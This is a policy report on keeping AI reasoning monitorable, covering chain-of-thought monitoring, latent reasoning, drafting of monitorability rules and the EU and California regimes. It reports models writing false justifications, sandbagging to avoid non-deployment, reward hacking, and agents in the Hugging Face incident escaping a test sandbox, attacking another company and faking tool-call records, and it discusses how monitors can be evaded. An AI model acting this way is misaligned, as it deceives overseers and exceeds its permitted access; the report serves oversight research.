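# Requiring AI reasoning to be monitorable without requiring it to be in natural language

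## How can anyone monitor what an AI model is reasoning?

Chain-of-thought monitoring is the practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working towards an answer or an action, for signs that it is about to do something harmful. AI developers treat this as one layer of their safety work, but it works only if the model writes such text and includes the relevant information, and future models may do neither. A rule to keep models' reasoning checkable could therefore require readable text, or it could require only that a monitor detect dangerous intent, whether by reading text, inspecting the model's internal activity or using some other method. The choice between these rules depends on how the models compute.

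### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on the lists and passes the results to the next. These intermediate numbers are called the model's activations, and a person who looks at them directly sees only numbers. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

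Researchers use "depth" to mean how far a model can get in a single pass through its layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even today's most advanced models cannot solve a complex problem in one pass. So they write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue from there, much as a person uses scratch paper.

Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting models to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length before they answer. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The score usually depends on the final answer and not on the text before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from AI companies, universities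 and safety organisations, describes this as an opportunity, because reasoning that nobody scores may contain things that training has driven out of the model's answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The main argument for relying on this text concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Its computation is like a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information can move up from one layer to the next, and it can move right as it rises because each layer can use what the model has already computed for earlier tokens. It cannot move down. If the model computes a result in layer 60, layer 5 cannot use that result, at that token or any later one, until the model writes a token. The new token enters at the bottom of the grid, so every layer can use the information it carries.

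A model with *L* layers can perform at most *L* layer-steps in sequence before something has to pass through a written token. Researchers call the longest such unwritten sequence the model's opaque serial depth. If the model writes *T* tokens, the longest possible sequence grows to about *T* × *L*. For example, a model with 100 layers could perform at most 100 steps in sequence without writing a token, but about a million if it wrote 10,000 tokens. Each step can do a lot of work in parallel, so a single pass can still do a lot of computation, but it can't solve problems that need a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before.

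Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can, by default, understand what the model stores there. The second claim is less well supported. Models tend to use words as people do because they learn from human writing, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using ordinary words as a private code.

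The argument about difficult tasks extends to dangerous ones only if the worst harms require long reasoning. The position paper says this is likely for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control or sabotages work without detection. It leaves open whether this is true in general, and says there will likely be exceptions as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, a model that already has permission to delete a database can do so without a long plan.

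Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models often fail to keep information out of the chain of thought even when instructed to. This tendency lets a monitor catch some misbehaviour on easier tasks too, though a later model could lose it.

### What the text leaves out

Even where a model needs its chain of thought, the text records only part of what happens. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in April 2025. They gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers,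 the models often wrote a false justification without mentioning the hint. Korbak thinks people make too much of such results, because researchers tend to choose tasks that a model can do without writing anything, where the written reasoning may be just for show.

The hint experiments measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor, with given access, can detect a specified property of a model's reasoning or behaviour. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that detection does not require the written reasoning to have caused the decision. If a model writes "Let's hack" before it cheats on a test, a monitor can use that sentence to detect the cheating, whether or not the sentence contributed to it.

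More text does not always help the monitor, either. In a simulated security exercise that Exame also describes, the UK's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model to check logs in which another had committed a violation. The monitoring model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of logs or explain the higher miss rate, and the institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots, so the result may not carry over to other monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states the more usual finding, that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

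### How the text could stop being informative

Training pressure is the best-known threat to monitorability. If developers score the chain of thought itself, perhaps to shorten it or keep out offensive content, training favours text that satisfies the scorer, whatever computation produced it. Korbak cites work by Bowen Baker of OpenAI in which rewarding a model based on a chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts made the model harder to monitor. The pressure can also be indirect. Much the same machinery produces the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look better too. If developers keep using a monitor to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating, the cheating that remains may be what the monitor missed.

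Training can also improve monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training substantially restored it in model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, in this case degraded monitorability. Training also improved it in models that had not been degraded. Developers who want informative reasoning can therefore train for it instead of leaving the reasoning alone.

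The language of a model's reasoning may drift even when training puts no pressure on the text. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers doesn't reward a model for using words as people do, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models moved away from legible English under such training. Reasoning models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, but nobody has established how much this hampers a monitor.

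Latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's activations, leaves no text to read. Every model does some of it, and the amount appears to be growing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting ordinary text also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought looks like. The researchers call silent reasoning ability and this kind of control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The evidence on control is mixed, since earlier OpenAI work found that control decreased with additional post-training, the stage at which developers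 refine a model after its initial training on text. The evidence on silent reasoning is more consistent, and draganover (2026) collects further support for its link with text prediction in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

A change of architecture could increase latent reasoning much faster. Some experimental models replace the written steps with a small number of continuous states, which are lists of numbers that never become words. This is more efficient but leaves no readable chain. Another design, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. If the whole stack repeats *R* times, the maximum number of unwritten reasoning steps rises from *L* to *R* × *L*. With two passes, most long reasoning still depends on text, but with thousands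 it might not. "Neuralese" is the informal name for the extreme case, in which a model reasons at length in a form that humans cannot reliably understand. Hashim relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

### What a monitor can look at

A monitor is a person, model or tool that examines an AI model for signs of a specified property. Often it is a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning as it is produced and flags suspicious passages. The developer can then block the first model's action, substitute a safer one or look more closely.

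A monitor can examine a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its internal activity and its actions. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. Internal activity is present whether or not the model writes anything, but understanding it requires interpretability tools, which infer from activations what a model represents or computes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged in its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) that such tools could not yet replace the chain of thought. Actions, such as commands, file changes and messages, cause the damage, but a log of them often doesn't show their purpose.

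The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows what reasoning adds to such a log. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, broke out of it and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The reasoning showed that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts the agents had faked some of the recorded tool calls, but they showed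 no similar interest in manipulating their chains of thought.

All this reading took place after the incident. OpenAI had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work. Its technical report claims that the system it has since deployed would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the company made that estimate after it knew what had happened. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting a sign in one transcript is different from raising working alarms across millions. METR's experience partly supports this objection. Its investigators found snippets of reasoning hard to interpret out of context and had to delegate most of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 27 June a conventional security tool flagged suspicious network activity from an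 earlier run of the same test. Responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules to protect this kind of oversight can govern detection results, model design or disclosure. An outcome requirement sets a detection result that developers must reach but lets them choose the method. It might require a monitor to catch a given share of sabotage attempts without exceeding a given rate of false alarms. An architecture limit restricts how developers may build a model, for example by capping how much it may compute between readable steps. A disclosure duty requires developers to report evidence on monitorability but sets no minimum standard.

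Suppose one developer builds a looped transformer and a tool that very reliably detects dangerous intent in its activations. The model could meet an outcome requirement, but an architecture limit might forbid it however good the tool was. Suppose another developer keeps the standard transformer but trains its chain of thought until the text is bland and useless to a monitor. That model complies with the architecture limit but fails the outcome requirement unless another detection method works. Under a disclosure duty, both developers could go ahead if they published what they found.

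Existing recommendations, which are voluntary, mix these approaches. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and to consider the scores in training and deployment decisions. The Frontier Model Forum also favours publication, and wants developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". This is in effect a soft architecture limit that lapses once another method achieves the same outcome. Neither document quantifies "similar" or "sufficient". Korbak and colleagues thought it unclear what level of monitorability would ensure safety in a given domain, and an outcome requirement cannot be applied until someone sets that level.

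## What would a rule that leaves the means open have to say?

An outcome requirement has to specify several things besides the required level of detection. In full, it would read roughly as follows: when a developer uses model *M* for purpose *U*, monitor *N*, with access *A*, must flag property *P* in at least *x*% of the cases that contain it and in at most *y*% of the cases that don't, after testers have made effort *E* to bring out the model's ability to hide it. The drafter needs to define every letter, because the developer will define any that are left open, probably in whatever way lets the model pass.

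### Filling in the blanks

A rule that covered only released products would have missed the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI told METR it did not intend for production, as Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) contains wording that would cover such models. It applies to every internal general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes but not specialised image generators. Redwood, an organisation that studies how to keep AI models under control, wrote this for a disclosure scheme, but a drafter could reuse it. The threshold rises as public models improve, and it catches a hard-to-monitor design while the company can still abandon it fairly easily. Somebody would still have to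 judge the capability of a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The rule would also have to specify the model's use and settings. A model with write access to a company's servers can do more damage than the same model answering questions about spreadsheets. How long the developer lets a model think may also affect how easy it is to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. A developer could often replace a model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and get better monitorability at about the same capability, though this takes more computation. Passing a monitorability test at one setting therefore doesn't show that a model would pass at another.

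An outcome requirement lets the developer choose the monitor, but the monitor that passes the test has to be the one that runs afterwards. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach, but, as Henry stresses, that monitor was not running at the time. The rule therefore has to require monitoring, because requiring only that models be "monitorable" would not address that failure.

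A rule that allows activation-based monitoring should probably require developers to keep either the activations or both the model and the transcripts. A developer that has the model and a transcript can usually recompute the activations by running the text through the model again. If it discards the model and never saved the activations, that evidence is gone. Text remains readable without the model. Investigators could read the agents' transcripts weeks later, even though METR could not query the main model and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

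Redwood also wants monitors to see both actions and reasoning. An agent could use hidden reasoning to plan harm so discreet that a monitor watching only its actions might miss it. If nobody watched its actions, it could do the harm openly, without much reasoning.

The rule needs to set a maximum false alarm rate as well as a minimum detection rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would catch all the sabotage and be useless. It also needs to set a deadline for alarms, since an alarm that arrives after an agent has wiped the backups is of limited use.

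Both rates are meaningful only if there is something to detect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a language model with an unusual design, has no result for one type of test because the model never misbehaved in it. A model that behaves well in a test may be harmless or may just not have tried to cause harm, so a regulator should not treat the missing result as a pass. The rule therefore includes a blank for effort. Testers prompt or train the model to attempt the harm, then see whether the monitor catches it.

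Finally, the rule would have to specify who checks the result. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post that discusses the design of GPT-6 Astra, grants that damage to monitorability matters more than whether particular steps are recurrent. But it adds that people outside OpenAI have no direct evidence that the design did no such damage. They would still have none if the rule let developers grade their own tests.

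### Why no model is monitorable on its own

A rule shortened to "frontier models must be 95% monitorable" would have no definite meaning. Guan and colleagues point out that monitorability depends on how much the monitor can understand as well as on how much the model reveals. In their example, a model explains itself truthfully in French to a monitor that knows no French. The model is unmonitorable for that monitor, even though its explanation contains everything the monitor needs.

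How much a monitor detects depends on the monitor and what it is shown, as well as on the model being monitored. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor detected more when it had more time to think, and that asking the model follow-up questions and passing the new reasoning to the monitor helped substantially in many of their test environments. Monitors that saw everything generally did better than those that saw only the chain of thought or only the actions and final answer. The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse when it gave one OpenAI model the full reasoning of another.

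Who picks the monitor also matters. Exame reports that in that British exercise, OpenAI temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If a rule didn't cover the choice of monitor, a developer could impose a similar restriction and still comply.

How well monitoring works depends as much on the situation as on the monitor. Earlier work found that monitors reading the chain of thought catch cheating on coding tasks very reliably, but results were mixed for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, offer a partial explanation. A model may need to write out some of its reasoning to do a task, but not the part the monitor is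 looking for. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient might have to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account silently in a single pass.

They tested this on a hard diagnosis task. Among correct answers that the model could not have reached without a chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and one clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the text almost never mentioned either influence. The tasks were harmless and the models were fairly small open ones, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a frontier model could hide sabotage. The distinction still matters for drafting, because a plan that takes hundreds of steps may show up in the text when a small bias in a code review doesn't, and passing a test made up only of the first kind of case would give no assurance about the second. The rule therefore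 has to state which situations its required rate covers, and those situations have to resemble the intended use.

### What counts as "dangerous intent"?

Korbak and colleagues write about monitoring chains of thought for "the intent to misbehave". The phrase suits a research proposal, but a tester has to sort runs into those that show such intent and those that don't, and people can mean quite different things by intent.

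They may mean that the model has a harmful goal, whether or not it ever acts on it. This definition covers a model that is waiting for a better opportunity, which many safety researchers worry about. It is also the hardest definition for testers to check, because when a monitor reports no harmful goal in an ordinary model, they have no independent record to compare that report with.

Experiments can measure inner influences only indirectly. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time when its prompt contains a hint, and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If the hint doesn't stop the model from reaching that answer in other ways, it must account for at least 20 of every 60 such answers given with the hint. But the experiment can't identify which ones, so Bürger and colleagues make claims only about sets of responses, not single responses. They add that the "key" influences on a computation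 are neither directly observable nor well specified.

Whether an explanation counts as faithful can depend on the test used. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which a hint shaped a model's written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a simple test of whether they mentioned the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Hints are also easier to study than goals, because testers can remove a hint but can't remove a supposed goal from an ordinary model to see what it would have done otherwise. Model organisms help because researchers know which flaw they trained in, but a goal that arises by accident may look different inside the model.

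A more testable definition requires a plan, meaning something in the text or activations that represents steps towards a harmful result and causes the model to take them. Testers can check whether the model goes on to take those steps. They can also cut the plan out of the text, let the model continue from that point and see whether it takes the steps less often. In principle they can do the same with activations by suppressing the relevant pattern, but they have to find it first. If the model forms the plan again after testers remove it, the plan will appear to have had no effect even if it did.

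This definition leaves out plans that the model abandons, or saves for an occasion that never arises in testing. It also leaves out harm that needs no plan, and influences that bias many small steps without forming a plan. Requiring causation may also be stricter than a monitor needs, as the "Let's hack" example showed. A drafter who required causation and accepted only text as evidence would in effect require models to write down everything that matters to their decisions, which no current model does.

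The remaining option is to define the property by observable misbehaviour, with a list of forbidden acts such as disabling a monitor, copying the model's own weights or planting a flaw in code. Testers can build situations in which these acts are easy to label. Guan and colleagues gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any model that passed the automated checks must have cheated. But some misbehaviour looks innocent from outside. In another test, they told a model in the prompt that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. The model reasoned, "So choose C to be wrong," but its answer alone would have looked like an honest mistake. A list also misses any misbehaviour its drafters didn't think of.

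Only the inner-state definition requires assuming that models really have intentions. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay of Stanford's centre for legal informatics, who argue that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. They propose judging an AI system's conduct partly by how far it went beyond what a human directed and whether it kept pursuing an objective past obstacles. Redwood similarly describes a model's motives as the outcomes its actions optimise for, if any, or other drives and rules of thumb that accurately predict its behaviour.

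Courts, however, decide such questions after the event, with the record in front of them, whereas a monitor may have only seconds to decide. The word "intent" can also cause problems in a statute. Huq's *When Autonomous AI Breaks the Law* discusses an example from the Law Commission of England and Wales in which an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. If the offence requires knowledge or recklessness and nobody can establish either, the company may not be criminally liable. A monitoring rule that used "intent" without defining it would invite a similar argument over whether the model had any.

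The most workable approach is probably to label the test runs in which the model commits a listed act, then require the monitor to flag those runs before the act succeeds, using any sign it can find. "Dangerous intent" then means whatever in a run predicts a listed act. This approach would not cover a model that never commits a listed act during testing, unless the testers can induce it to.

### Hubinger's proposal

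In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule that avoids the word "intent". AI labs would agree to deploy a model internally only if, even with good elicitation, it fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use whatever interpretability techniques the lab uses in practice.

Hubinger starts from the argument that developers now rely on most when they report on misalignment risk, which is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. He thinks this is true mainly because such sabotage is hard enough that models have to discuss the details in their chains of thought, and because they are poor at controlling what they write there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found little such control across leading reasoning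 models, which supports the second reason. The later study by Pachocki and colleagues suggests that this may not last. It also describes monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, so Anthropic is not the only developer that depends on it.

The tests Hubinger has in mind resemble SHADE-Arena, a set of exercises in which a model has an ordinary main task and a harmful side task that it must complete secretly. A monitor of about the same capability watches for anything suspicious. The exercises test whether the model *could* fool the monitor when it tries its best. The rule doesn't depend on whether the model would choose to do so in normal use. Testers don't have to label the model's intent, because they assigned the sabotage themselves.

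Hubinger considers elicitation the trickiest part. He would begin by training the model directly to complete such tasks without triggering the monitor, and he thinks current models would still fail. He expects this to be too severe in the long run, and would then prefer to apply only as much training pressure as the model would realistically face in normal development. He thinks the first step might be a joint statement by the labs, a call for legislation or some form of transparency, rather than a full ban.

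He expects both sides of the argument over readable reasoning to accept the rule, given what each side already claims. Those who want to protect the chain of thought mostly fear that neuralese, or training that puts pressure on the text, could help a model hide sabotage. Their opponents mostly reply that monitoring won't suffer. Some think that supervising the reasoning during training will encourage models to lay out more of it, while others think interpretability tools will read whatever the text leaves out. If the opponents are right, they should be able to show it in the tests, so the rule wouldn't stop them. If they are wrong, the rule blocks the models its supporters fear.

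People agree less here than this suggests, because some also think that neuralese makes a model more likely to scheme. A test of whether a monitor can catch sabotage doesn't address that worry.

Hubinger also argues that a blocked developer can always unblock itself. The rule limits capability because a model that becomes good enough at covert sabotage will fail, but that limit depends on the monitor, so the developer can improve its monitoring or interpretability until the monitor is again stronger than the model. If the model failed because of a change that made its reasoning harder to read, such as a new architecture or training against the text, the developer can reverse the change. An ordinary transformer that had simply grown large enough to plan sabotage silently would fail the same test, which would push its developer towards interpretability. Critics object that reversing a finished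 training run is so expensive that developers would dispute the test result instead.

The proposal fills in the blanks for the use (internal deployment), the property (sophisticated sabotage) and the monitor's access. The phrase "in practice" is valuable because it rules out a tool that a lab uses only for the test. The proposal gives no detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Without that limit, a lab could pass by setting its monitor to flag almost everything during the test, unless the rule also required the alarm threshold that the lab uses in practice. The rule also doesn't cover harms other than sabotage, such as helping a user build a weapon.

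### Three clauses applied to one model

Suppose a developer wants to use a coding agent called Heron on the developer's own software. Heron is a looped transformer that writes brief reasoning in fluent English but does part of its planning in the loops, without writing it out. Testers train Heron to attempt sabotage and collect 1,000 attempts, along with 10,000 honest runs. A monitor that is given only the text flags 600 of the attempts. One that is given actions and activations but no text flags 900, and one that is given all three flags 970. Each monitor also falsely flags 100 of the honest runs, or 1%.

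The first draft clause names text:

> A developer may deploy a model internally only if the model writes out its reasoning in language that a competent reader can understand.

Heron passes because its English is clear, even though someone reading it would miss 400 of the 1,000 attempts. A model that wrote nothing would fail even if another monitor caught every attempt. A stricter clause could test how useful the text is. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) favour something closer to this in the Lawfare essay *Suspicious Minds*. According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, they want companies to agree more formally on a minimum of chain-of-thought monitorability and to advance capabilities only while monitoring remains intact. If that minimum were detecting 95% of attempts from the text alone, Heron would fail because only 60% can be detected that way, although the developer's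 full system catches 97%.

The second clause names only detection:

> A developer may deploy a model internally only if a monitor can detect at least 95% of the model's attempts at sabotage.

Heron fails with the text-only monitor and passes with the full one, but it would also pass with a monitor that flagged every run. The clause requires only that a monitor *can* detect sabotage, so the developer could switch off the activation tool after the test, perhaps because it slows Heron down, and still comply.

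The third clause combines detection with a conditional duty to keep the text:

> A developer may deploy a model internally only if, in the regulator's test, the monitoring system running in that deployment flags at least 95% of sabotage attempts before they succeed and at most 1% of honest runs. The model must write out its reasoning in readable language unless the system meets both rates without that text.

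If the 970 alarms came in time, Heron passes as long as the full system stays on. Its developer can't yet drop the text, because detection without it reaches only 90%. A successor that wrote no reasoning couldn't pass until the other methods reached the required 95%. If the developer instead trained Heron's text to be bland, the text would still be readable, but overall detection might fall below 95%, and Heron would then fail.

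The third clause still leaves the choice of situations and the amount of elicitation to "the regulator's test", and "readable language" can be hard to apply. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports monitorability similar to that of the ordinary Gemma model, perhaps partly because the tests ran over many blocks, which the model writes in sequence. It also suggests that the model may sometimes reason in ways that are not transparent. A regulator could apply the detection rates to such a model without rewording them. But to apply the duty to keep readable text, the regulator would have to decide whether it covers only the finished blocks or also the drafts that the model overwrites.

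## What do AI laws, company commitments and disclosure proposals ask for now?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators access to models' chains of thought, lists transparency into them among possible safety measures, and has developers report when they become harder to read. It doesn't set a detection rate or oblige a model to write out any reasoning. California law, company practice and most current proposals also rely mainly on disclosure, so each company largely decides for itself how much monitorability is enough.

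### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that only such powerful models make possible. The Code of Practice describes how they can do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods. The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act binds developers whichever route they choose, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce it, for example by requesting information, gaining access to models or recalling them.

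The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. Three are help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter mentions chains of thought in several places, with varying force:

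| Provision | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5, monitoring after release | Watching parts of a model that outsiders can't see, "e.g. hidden chains-of-thought" | An example that signatories must take into account |
| Measure 3.5, outside access | Free access for independent evaluators to the chains of thought of the most capable released version, "if available" | A duty, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe |
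| Measure 5.1, training data | Filtering out data that might cause "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" | An example |
| Measure 5.1, emerging methods | Techniques for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | An example |
| Measure 7.5, reporting | Telling regulators "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | An example of information that signatories have a duty to report |
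| Appendix 3.4, testing | Access for evaluation teams to activations, chains of thought and other technical details | A duty to give adequate access, with these items included "as appropriate" |

The examples in Measure 5.1 are options, so a signatory can leave out chain-of-thought transparency and use something else. It must adopt safety measures that are appropriate for the risk and still work when someone tries to defeat them. A developer that monitored activations well enough could meet that requirement without any readable text.

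Under Measure 3.5, outside evaluators get the chain of thought only "if available", so a developer whose model reasons without writing it out doesn't have to give them a substitute. Appendix 3.4 partly fills this gap, because the teams that test a model may need its activations as well as its text. An outcome requirement would need both kinds of evidence too.

### What European developers have to report

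A signatory must give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes the model's architecture in general terms and how it differs from the developer's other models. It includes all test results relevant to the systemic risks, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It also lists every safety measure and its limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, a risk that also comes with training a model against its own monitor.

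Under the Code, the developer has to justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a developer that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, one such condition is that the text no longer reveals the information needed for monitoring. If that happened after release, the developer would have to update the report. A loss of monitorability could therefore require the developer to reassess the model, even though the Code never defines monitorability.

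Measure 7.5 covers changes that affect how developers or regulators should manage risk across the field. Its example concerns how legible the text is to humans, which is narrower than whether a monitor can detect anything in it. Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, produced perfectly legible text that still revealed only 60% of sabotage attempts. But the example illustrates a broader category, "information relevant to assessing the effectiveness of mitigations". A fall in detection would belong in that category however legible the text was, and so would the decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office may let a developer that acts in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send an interim report with this information and its reasons for going ahead.

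Signatories send most of this to the AI Office alone. They publish summaries of their reports only as far as needed to manage the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. They also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years, and the AI Office can request it.

The reports also wouldn't cover some models, because a Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. A company wouldn't have to write one for a research model it never intends to sell, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Signatories do have to assess risks throughout development, though, and the Code's definition of "use" includes a company's use of its own model.

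### Does the Code accept other means?

The Code does set an outcome requirement for overall risk. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, usually through measurable tiers of model capability, and must justify the definition. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities or someone circumvents or switches off safety measures. A company could require its monitor to catch 95% of sabotage attempts, or it could use criteria that don't mention monitoring.

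In the Code's introductory recitals, signatories agree that alternative methods merit "consideration for wider adoption" if developers can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The Code's definition of "appropriate" also includes innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. A developer that relies on such a method must keep a record of its reasons in case the AI Office asks.

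The Code's rules on protecting model weights from theft are more precise about substituting one method for another. An appendix lists a standard method for each security objective. For example, the standard method for reducing the risk that a model copies itself out of the company's systems is to use sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. A signatory may use a different method if it achieves the same objective and the signatory explains how in the Model Report. The Code has no equivalent clause for monitoring reasoning. A drafter could write one that names detecting dangerous intent as the objective and readable reasoning as the standard method. Unlike the security appendix, such a clause would probably need a numerical threshold, because two monitors can both "detect" sabotage at very different rates.

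### American law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, also lets companies choose their methods, but its main aim is to produce evidence, so this report classes it as mainly a disclosure duty. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), the law relies on AI companies to design their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well those practices work. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

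The summary of the Carnegie report doesn't mention chains of thought or monitorability. The statute itself might, since a summary can leave out a clause, but the design the summary describes doesn't depend on any particular technique. A company could promise in its framework, the document that sets out its risk practices, to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, and the state could then check that claim. The state would have less to check at a company that made no such promise.

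California still has some room to change this without a new law. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. If the state expected companies to explain how they would notice a model hiding its plans, those that rely on reading chains of thought would have to say so. A later decline in monitorability would then be easier to challenge, though companies would still have no minimum level to meet. The Carnegie report presents the law as a first step that generates evidence for later policies, and it says California needs to get better at evaluating models.

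According to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a bipartisan federal AI safety bill had stalled, although lawmakers were taking regulation more seriously and states and cities had recently become active.

### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published concerns about how well people can monitor their recent models. Davies and Bearman (2026) quote several of these statements in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful Mythos models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but added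 that the model's written reasoning remained legible and informative and that the model did not spontaneously obscure it.

These disclosures are voluntary, and admissions that go against the companies' commercial interest are fairly credible. But the disclosures are hard to compare because, as Davies and Bearman point out, the companies rely mainly on private tests and settings that outsiders can't easily replicate. A reader can learn that Astra is less monitorable than OpenAI's earlier models, but not how its monitorability compares with Argon's.

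OpenAI released Astra despite what it had disclosed. The disclosure drew heavy scrutiny, and Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and called for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman take the episode as evidence that disclosure can damage a company's reputation, but that the damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

OpenAI's safety cases rest partly on monitorability. A company could in principle turn such a safety case into an internal outcome requirement by setting in advance how far monitoring could deteriorate before the case failed. Without such a limit, it could respond to a decline by giving more weight to other safeguards, such as isolating the model or limiting who can use it. That might be reasonable, but outsiders would have no earlier standard to judge the decision by.

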